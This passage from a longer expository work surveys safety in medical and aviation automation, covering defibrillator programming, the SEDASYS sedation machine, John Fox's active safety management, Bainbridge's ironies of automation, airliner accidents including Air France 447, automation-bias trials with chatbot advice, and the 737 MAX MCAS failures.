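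The device detects the electrical signal of each heartbeat in a ventricle, one of the heart's lower chambers, and measures the time since the last one. An interval of 300 milliseconds corresponds to 200 beats a minute. In a typical design, the device starts a timer when most of the last ten or so intervals are shorter than a programmed threshold. If the heart is still beating too fast when the timer runs out, the device treats it. For a regular rhythm, it may first try a short burst of painless pacing pulses, slightly faster than the heartbeat, to interrupt the abnormal electrical circuit. For a faster or more chaotic rhythm, it charges a capacitor, checks the heart again and delivers a shock.

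Heart rate alone cannot show whether a rhythm is dangerous. Atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart's upper chambers, can drive the ventricles at 180 beats a minute without being immediately life-threatening, and hard exercise can raise the pulse above a low threshold. Doctors can therefore switch on further tests, which check how suddenly the fast rhythm began, how regular it is, and whether the shape of the electrical signal matches the patient's normal beats. These tests reduce mistakes, but a very strict one may withhold treatment from someone who needs it.

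The device can also miscount heartbeats. Each beat produces a second, smaller electrical wave as the muscle recovers, and if the device counts both waves, it reads a harmless pulse of 110 as a deadly 220. A cracked wire can also produce electrical noise that resembles very rapid beats. In an earlier trial called MADIT II, about one in nine defibrillator patients received at least one inappropriate shock, most often because of atrial fibrillation. These shocks are painful, and patients may come to dread them.

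### MADIT-RIT and the cost of acting early

The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested whether devices were treating fast rhythms too readily. It enrolled 1,500 patients who were at risk of a dangerous rhythm from the ventricles but had not yet had one. All received devices made by Boston Scientific, which also paid for the trial. The investigators randomly assigned the patients to one of three ways of programming the device and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

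| Programming | At 170–199 beats a minute | At 200 or more | Patients treated inappropriately | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | 20% | 7% |
| High-rate | Record only | Treat after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3% |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds, or 2.5 seconds from 250 beats | 5% | 4% |

Most of the inappropriate treatments were pacing rather than shocks. The two new settings reduced inappropriate treatments by at least three-quarters, without a significant increase in fainting.

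The share of patients treated for rhythms that the device had identified correctly also fell, from 22% with conventional programming to 9% with the high-rate setting and 6% with the delayed one. Many of those rhythms would presumably have stopped on their own, so a device could classify a rhythm correctly and still treat a patient who did not need treatment. In Leveson's terms, this was a fault in the requirement rather than in the program, and doctors could correct it by changing a few numerical settings.

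The lower death rate is harder to interpret. The difference between high-rate and conventional programming was statistically significant, but it was based on 16 deaths against 34, and death was not the trial's main outcome. The reduction with delayed programming fell just short of significance. Unnecessary pacing can sometimes turn a tolerable rhythm into a dangerous one, and shocks may injure the heart, but the trial did not establish why fewer patients died. Its thresholds also do not suit everyone, because a patient with a known dangerous rhythm at 160 beats a minute needs a device that will treat it.

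### SEDASYS: approved in 2013, withdrawn in 2016

Johnson & Johnson's SEDASYS gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Propofol works and wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient's breathing, and there is no antidote. In the United States, anaesthetists usually gave it. The machine monitored breathing, blood oxygen and circulation, and a voice in an earpiece regularly asked the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient did not respond or showed signs of trouble, the machine reduced or stopped the drug, but only a clinician could raise the dose.

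In a trial of 1,000 patients, those sedated by SEDASYS had less severe drops in blood oxygen than patients whose doctors and nurses used older sedatives. The FDA nevertheless rejected the machine in 2010, against the advice of its expert panel. It approved the machine on appeal in May 2013, but only for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults, and required someone trained in anaesthesia to be immediately available.

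These conditions weakened the case for buying the machine, which was meant to save the cost of an anaesthetist, because hospitals still had to keep one available. It also could not provide the deep sedation that many American doctors and patients had come to expect, and the trial had not compared it with an anaesthetist giving propofol. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling SEDASYS in March 2016 because of poor sales, not a safety recall. Later that year the FDA approved an insulin pump that adjusted part of the insulin dose automatically.

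### John Fox and systems that reason about hazards

Engineers or doctors set the safety limits for SmartCare, implanted defibrillators and SEDASYS in advance. John Fox, a British cognitive scientist who joined the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in 1981 to work on medical AI, wanted medical software to work out some of its precautions itself. He describes his efforts in *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

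In the early 1990s Fox set up the Rigorously Engineered Decisions (RED) project to develop a general design for software that could make decisions and carry out plans at least as reliably as a person doing comparable work. He saw that medical AI could cause harm if programmers made mistakes, if the medical knowledge in the system was wrong, or if doctors who relied on the system lost their own skills.

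His group also developed PROforma, a formal language for describing medical care so that a computer can carry it out. It has four kinds of task: an enquiry obtains information, a decision chooses between options, an action does something, and a plan combines other tasks in order. A PROforma decision lists the arguments for and against each option, so a doctor can see why the software recommends a drug. The European Federation of Medical Informatics awarded the group a gold medal for the language in 1996.

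Fox and the computer scientist Subrata Das set out their approach to safety in *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000). They thought the usual practice of listing hazards and adding safeguards in advance was not enough on its own in medicine, because there are too many combinations of illness and treatment for designers to foresee them all. They proposed that the software should also contain general knowledge about hazards and apply it while treating a patient, which Fox calls active safety management.

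The cancer drug cisplatin, for example, can damage the kidneys, especially in a dehydrated patient. A conventional program might contain a specific instruction to give fluids first. A program of the kind Fox and Das proposed would instead have a general rule to look for harm a planned action could cause and try to prevent it. It would use that rule and its information about the drug to add the fluids and schedule kidney tests. If another doctor later ordered an antibiotic that also harms the kidneys, the same rule would trigger a warning, even if no programmer had thought of that combination.

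The safety reasoning is itself software, and it can fail if its medical knowledge or data are wrong. On Qantas Flight 72, a protective function caused the injuries because it acted on false readings. Safety reasoning is also harder to test because engineers cannot list in advance everything the program might infer. They can check an interlock that switches off a beam far more thoroughly, though it does much less.

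Fox gives mainly commercial reasons for industry's lack of interest. He had assumed that AI researchers would recognise a duty of care like that of drug manufacturers, but later called this naive. Companies that sold AI tools concentrated on winning and keeping customers. Proving that a product was safe cost money and might reveal that it worked less well than they claimed. He was also surprised by developers' confidence that the worst would not happen, or that someone else would deal with it if it did. He believed most AI researchers thought safety was either irrelevant to their scientific questions or science fiction.

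Fox was recalling a proposal of his own that failed to catch on, and he offers no survey of the companies' reasons. Another possible reason is that a product as narrow as SmartCare had less need of general reasoning about hazards. Its designers restricted it to recovering patients, one mode of ventilation and three measurements, so that fixed limits and a fallback could cover most of the foreseeable dangers. Fox thought existing techniques were useful for specialist systems in situations that their designers could anticipate. He was more worried about systems with broader abilities, which would face hazards nobody had foreseen, and he expected that AI would need regulation much as medicines do.

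## People supervising automation in cockpit and clinic

John Fox's worry that doctors who relied on software would lose their own skills was already familiar in industry. A decade earlier, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had written about the operators of automated plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest. The remaining work is mostly rare and difficult, and automation has removed the everyday tasks that used to prepare operators for it.

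Her argument depends on four claims about people:

- **Manual skill fades without use.** An experienced operator who has only watched a process for years may control it like a beginner, overcorrecting until it swings around its target.
- **Knowledge fades too.** People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on knowledge from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.
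- **People cannot watch for rare events.** In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when little happened.
- **Taking over requires context.** Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time.

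A person usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual just when the operator has less. Bainbridge also thought it made little sense to have an operator supervise a computer that was installed because it decides faster and better than the operator, who cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She did not try to measure whether these problems outweigh the benefits of automation.

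### Mode confusion at Strasbourg, Moscow and Nagoya

An autopilot has many modes, and the same pilot action can have different effects in each. Mode confusion occurs when the crew is mistaken about what the system is doing.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg. The published approach required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at the normal speed. Pilots used the same knob to set either an angle or a vertical speed, and selected between them with a push-button. The display showed "−3.3" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and "−33" for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

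According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the crew tried to enter a descent angle without noticing that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* reports that the cockpit recording shows the pilots intended a 3.3-degree descent, but that the investigators never conclusively established a mode error. They also considered a faulty button or a corrupted value, which they thought very improbable. Whatever the reason, the crew did not notice that they were descending four times too fast, with the nose low and the speed rising. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed in four digits, so that "−3300" no longer looked like an angle.

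A year before Strasbourg, an Interflug Airbus A310 nearly crashed at Moscow because its captain and autopilot were working against each other. On 11 February 1991, air traffic control told the crew to abandon their landing because the runway was occupied. They selected go-around mode, in which the autopilot makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The captain thought the nose was rising too steeply and pushed the control column forward, believing this would disengage the autopilot. The autopilot stayed on and counteracted his push by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to raise the nose.

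The autopilot eventually disconnected, but the pilots did not notice. With high thrust and the stabiliser still set to raise the nose, the aircraft climbed almost vertically, stalled and dived. It stalled four times in about six minutes and once fell below 1,500 feet before the pilots regained control. None of the 109 people on board was hurt.

A similar conflict killed 264 people at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, according to the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). The first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 accidentally triggered go-around mode during the approach. The crew tried to continue the landing, and he pushed the column forward to lower the nose while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise it. When the captain took over and decided to climb away, the stabiliser was almost at its nose-up limit. Full thrust raised the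 nose further and the aircraft stalled. In 1993 Airbus had offered a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in this mode by pushing firmly on the column, but China Airlines had not yet installed it.

These accidents support Bainbridge's claim that supervisors may lack the knowledge to intervene. They also suggest that the designers shared responsibility, because pilots learn in their first lessons to push forward to lower the nose, and on these aircraft doing so could make the situation worse.

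### The FAA study of 1996

After the Nagoya crash, the FAA set up a team with NASA, European regulators and university advisers to study how crews used automation on Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker airliners. The team read accident reports, incident reports and research, and met with airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. It often heard about "automation surprises", in which pilots asked themselves "What is it doing now?" or "What will it do next?" Pilots also disagreed about when to switch off the automation in an unusual situation.

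The FAA team found these problems to varying degrees in every fleet it examined, so it did not attribute them to one manufacturer's design. It blamed poor communication between organisations, inadequate training, and designers and regulators who lacked sufficient expertise in human performance. Certification rules considered mainly the crew's workload, and the team wanted regulators to also assess whether a cockpit design encouraged mistakes. It made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the British parliament. One was that manuals should state when the autopilot would disengage or change modes by itself.

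The team had no count of how often pilots became confused on ordinary flights. It relied heavily on incidents and interviews, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. It also acknowledged that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. Seventeen years later, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a group of American regulators, industry representatives and researchers, found that training and equipment had improved but pilots were still confusing modes.

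### Opposite orders over Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is meant to prevent a collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to measure their distance and closing speed, then divides the distance by the speed to estimate the time left. At cruising altitude, TCAS alerts the crew at about 48 seconds and issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, at about 35. Two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots are then just under nine nautical miles apart. If both have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre.

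On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. He noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descent advisory to the Boeing.

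The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction between TCAS and the controller but kept descending. The controller, who could not see the advisories on his screen, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board, 52 of them children.

German investigators found that international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, so its crew had some reason to obey the controller. Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew likewise followed a controller instead of a TCAS advisory, but international rules had not changed by the summer of 2002.

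Bainbridge had asked which decision a supervisor should accept when the computer's judgement is supposed to be better than a person's. The Tupolev's crew had to answer that question in seconds, without knowing what the Boeing's pilots were doing. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse an advisory when one crew does not comply, long before TCAS's successor, ACAS X, arrived. In this case the remedy gave people less discretion, because the manoeuvres work only if both crews follow the same plan.

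### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the Atlantic in 2011.

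| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot and then automatic thrust disconnect; speed on the left display drops from about 275 knots to 60 | Pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | Nose rises to 11 degrees over about ten seconds | Other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and later asks for a descent several times |
| 2:10:36 | Left display is correct again, at 223 knots; altitude is about 37,000 feet | Pilot flying has made some nose-down inputs |
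| 2:10:51 | Stall warning begins to sound continuously | Pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose again |
| Shortly after 2:11 | Aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet; all three speed displays agree | Pilot flying keeps making nose-up inputs |
| 2:11:42 | Aircraft is near 35,000 feet, soon falling at 10,000 feet a minute; stall warning stops | Captain returns |
| About 2:12:17 | Speeds become valid and the stall warning restarts | Pilot flying lowers the nose |
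| 2:13:32 | Aircraft approaches 10,000 feet | About 15 seconds later, both copilots are moving their sidesticks |
| 2:14:28 | Recording ends, with the nose 16 degrees up | |

In the original fault, the left display showed the wrong airspeed for only 29 seconds. The aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had held the usual pitch and thrust, but the loss of reliable airspeeds had also switched the flight controls to alternate law, a mode in which the software no longer prevented a stall.

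The stall warning then became misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the sensors are unreliable at such speeds. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its deepest. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed readings became valid and the warning resumed. A pilot who did not understand this could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem. The autopilot's disconnection met Bainbridge's recommendation that automatic systems should fail obviously, but the stall warning's failure did not.

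The accident fits her claims about skill and context well. Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous six months, but not at high altitude, where the air is thin and an aircraft responds differently to the controls. Their recorded stall exercises dated from their A320 training in 1998 and 2004. The pilots also took over suddenly, at night and in turbulence, after hours of automatic flight. Her claim about vigilance explains less, because they noticed the loss of airspeed within 11 seconds but had difficulty understanding the situation and controlling the aircraft.

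AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators as listing "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the events that led to the crash. Crews had kept control in at least a dozen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on similar aircraft, so automation had not left airline pilots in general unable to handle such failures. But their success made the hazard look more manageable than it was.

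### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents cannot show how often people would have made the same mistake without automation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people working with and without it. They asked 80 students to do a simplified flying task that included watching gauges and responding to certain events. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

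Students using the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid noticed 97%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The unaided students had the same dull task and did it well, so boredom alone cannot explain the missed events. The aid seems to have made students look less carefully. Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than pilots, so the percentages may not apply in a cockpit.

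*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar effect with a chatbot. In a trial between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received advice without errors. For the others, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

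Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If advice on the three unaltered cases helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether unreliable advice is worse than none. Errors in half the cases are also artificially frequent. Doctors might grow suspicious of a system that is wrong so often and trust a more accurate one more.

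*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes research with similar findings. People are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. The effect is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal, because a busy doctor then has a reason to stop looking.

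### Do skills really fade?

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying kept these skills better.

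This finding supports Bainbridge's claim about knowledge more than her claim about manual skill. But the sample was small, and the pilots had learned to fly by hand before they worked with so much automation. As Bainbridge warned, a generation trained on automated aircraft might have less skill to retain.

In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software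 was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was statistically significant, even after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. On days with AI, they found one in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than before they started using it.

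The rapid fall may have occurred because the doctors had grown used to the software's help and become less attentive, which is closer to automation bias than to a loss of ability. Skill is unlikely to have faded so quickly in doctors who averaged nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half their examinations without AI.

AI may not have caused the fall in detection rates. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, partly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might look less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous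 kind, found per patient did not change. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against blaming AI alone. A trial that randomly assigned doctors, rather than days, to work with or without AI could separate these explanations.

### Fewer errors in total

Automation can make people worse at catching its mistakes and still reduce the total number of errors. Suppose an unaided person misses 10% of the events that matter. An aid detects 95% of them, and the person using it misses 1% of the events it detects and 40% of the rest. The total missed is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. The person is four times as likely to miss an event the aid doesn't detect, but misses less than a third as many events overall.

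Real systems often show a net benefit. Challen and colleagues report that rule-based software for safe prescribing usually reduces errors. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of this gain is illusory, because doctors in the comparison groups may have been less careful after getting used to AI. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group says automated systems have contributed significantly to aviation's safety record.

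Good advice does not always improve a doctor's decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial published in 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 did not do significantly better, although GPT-4 by itself scored higher than either group. The doctors had not been specially trained to use it and sometimes failed to benefit when it was right. Telling people to be more sceptical of AI could therefore prevent some errors but cause others when the AI is right.

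People also correct errors that never appear in accident statistics. The PARC/CAST group found that pilots frequently deal with risks the aviation system relies on them to handle, but that few data sources record their successes. Comparing accidents caused by pilots with those caused by equipment therefore makes pilots look less useful than they are.

### Remedies

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practice regularly in a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody foresaw, so she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

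Aviation eventually adopted much of this advice. Flying magazine reported that after the Air France accident, the BEA recommended more realistic exercises, better simulators and a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds. In 2013 the FAA required US airlines to train pilots in a simulator to recover from full stalls, and gave the airlines several years to comply. The PARC/CAST group recommended giving pilots more opportunities to fly by hand and, in the longer term, designing autopilots with fewer and simpler modes. Simpler modes would give pilots less to remember, whereas training has to be repeated for every new crew.

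In medicine, researchers have tried warning doctors about doubtful AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light combining three other language models' judgements. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the uncertainty range ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

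Bainbridge had recommended "alarms on alarms" for dangerous events that people would otherwise miss, but she also asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. The traffic light has the same problem. If the three models make the same mistake, the light will be green when the advice is wrong, and doctors who have learned to rely on it will have less reason to check.

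## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–2026

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots to notice and correct the problem within seconds if an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved part of the tail when it should not. This was the kind of task that had worried Bainbridge. Two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. MCAS, which was involved in both crashes, was simple conventional software with no machine learning. It failed mainly because of what Boeing required it to do and what the company assumed about pilots, rather than because of its code.

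### Why the MAX needed MCAS

Regulators first certified the 737 in 1967. Boeing began developing the MAX, the twelfth derivative, in 2011 and gave it new, more economical engines with larger fans and reshaped housings. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that these engines were likely to change how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Certification rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as an aircraft approaches a stall, because a pilot could then stall the aircraft too easily.

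Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser. MCAS also served a commercial purpose by making the MAX handle so much like its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, that pilots of the older model would not need simulator training.

MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. It then moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second. MCAS stopped if a pilot used the electric trim switch, which also moves the stabiliser, but it could start again five seconds later. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted electric nose-down trim. Boeing designed the MAX so that this cutout did not work while MCAS was running, because a pilot approaching a stall would often be pulling back.

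In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, out of an available 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. Flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move it further at low speed, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A full activation now lasted about nine seconds instead of two, and two activations without a correction could push the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

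### The faulty sensor and the flight that landed

The MAX has two flight control computers and two angle-of-attack sensors, which are vanes that turn with the airflow. Each computer reads the sensor on its own side. The computers took turns running MCAS from one flight to the next, so on any flight MCAS depended on a single sensor.

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX after crews had reported repeated problems with the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT concluded that Xtra Aerospace, which had repaired the replacement sensor a year earlier, had most likely miscalibrated it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Xtra settled an enforcement case with the FAA but disputed the agency's findings. A test after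 installation should have revealed the error. The engineer said the sensor had passed, but the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

That evening, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and ran until landing, about 96 minutes later. MCAS then began trimming the nose down. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS had activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain realised the stabiliser was moving on its own and used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the nose-down movement returned almost immediately. He disconnected the trim again, and the crew continued to Jakarta, using a hand wheel to adjust the stabiliser.

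The captain reported that speed and altitude readings did not match, but he did not report the stick shaker or that the crew had used the cutout switches. Lion Air's duty manager treated the report as a routine fault, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

### Lion Air 610

On 29 October the stick shaker started as soon as the nose lifted from the runway in Jakarta. When the crew retracted the flaps about two minutes later, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps again, and extending them kept MCAS off for nearly three minutes. The flaps then came back up, with no discussion of the change on the cockpit recording.

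MCAS activated 21 times over the next five minutes, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. Meanwhile, the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. It called for comparing the speed displays with a table once the aircraft was stable, which MCAS made impossible. The controller knew of a "flight control problem" but not of an emergency, and gave the crew eight heading changes.

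The captain then handed over control without saying how much he had been trimming. The table shows what happened next. A lower trim setting means the stabiliser is pushing the nose down harder.

| Local time | Trim movement | Setting afterwards | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | MCAS, down for 8 seconds | 3.4, from 5.4 | |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, up for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS, down for 3 seconds; first officer, up for 1 | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
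| 6:31:19 | First officer, up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS, down for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, down for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |

The pull on the control column eventually reached 103 pounds. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only briefly, with both hands on the column. The aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

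The two Lion Air flights support different explanations of the crash. Boeing had assumed that pilots could handle an MCAS fault, and the first crew did. The second captain also kept the aircraft under control for several minutes by making large trim corrections. The first officer trimmed less and did not keep control, and his training records already noted difficulty with aircraft handling. But the first crew needed nearly four minutes to identify the problem, with a third pilot watching. The first captain had also discussed the new sensor with the engineer before take-off, whereas KNKT found no sign that the second crew had discussed the aircraft's recent faults.

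### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin telling crews to use the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trim. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) calls the circumstances strikingly similar to those of the first crash. The aircraft pitched towards the ground while its pilots struggled to raise the nose. Boeing later acknowledged that MCAS had contributed to both accidents.

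The bulletin had left MCAS in place and relied on pilots to recognise the fault and stop it. Regulators grounded the MAX that month. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing upgraded MCAS.

### How Boeing classified the hazard

Manufacturers sort possible failures into four categories: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, meaning it might increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. A major failure may occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, while a hazardous one must occur less than once in 10 million.

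The category influenced the software's design assurance level and determined how closely Boeing had to examine the design. For a hazardous failure, Boeing would have needed a fault tree and a failure modes and effects analysis, which works through what happens when each part fails. Because Boeing had chosen the major category, it did not have to do either. KNKT thought the failure modes and effects analysis would have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

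Boeing tested its classification in a flight simulator with the original 0.6-degree movement, but never with the full 2.5 degrees. The tests also moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading, so they did not reproduce the stick shaker and conflicting displays that a faulty sensor would cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim the nose fully back up after each one.

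Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that the crew would respond within three seconds. The captain of Lion Air 610 did pull back on the column less than two seconds after the first MCAS activation, but he did not use electric trim until MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. At the second activation he took eight seconds to use it. KNKT explains that pilots were reacting to the growing weight of the column, not to MCAS, which they did not know about. Pulling harder was a natural response, but it did not move the stabiliser back.

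Short corrections with the trim switch could also make matters worse, because each one reset MCAS, which could then move the stabiliser further down than the pilot had moved it up. To recover, a pilot had to trim for long enough, use the cutout switches, or stop using the trim switch. Boeing's assessment had assumed that pilots could use the cutout switches but would not need to.

### The single sensor

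KNKT argues that a more severe classification would have led Boeing to avoid using a single sensor. Its estimate of one sensor failure per million hours on the MAX, ten times the limit for a hazardous failure, is weak evidence because it rests on a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing had better data from older 737s. In more than 240 million flight hours over 17 years, the stick shaker had activated 25 times during or soon after take-off, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors. This is about once in 10 million hours, close to the hazardous limit.

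The failure rate alone might therefore have allowed a single sensor even if Boeing had classified the failure as hazardous. But a single sensor's failure rate was dozens of times higher than the limit for catastrophic failures, which is one per billion flight hours. The most consequential error was underestimating how bad a false activation could be. The 25 earlier events should also have prompted Boeing to ask what else a false reading would now trigger.

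Ten years before the Lion Air flight, the computers on Qantas Flight 72, an A330, acted on false angle-of-attack data despite having three sources. MCAS did not even compare the MAX's two sensors. They disagreed by 21 degrees throughout the Lion Air flight, which would have been a reason to keep MCAS off.

On that flight, MCAS activated when its sensor showed a high angle of attack, stopped when a pilot used electric trim, and resumed if the reading was still high, as Boeing had designed it to do. The House committee's staff argued that MCAS nevertheless did not meet its own design requirements, which suggests a failure in checking the design as well as in choosing it. KNKT attributed the false activations to reliance on one sensor and inadequate hazard assessment. More careful programming would not have helped, as with the braking logic at Warsaw.

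### What pilots did not know

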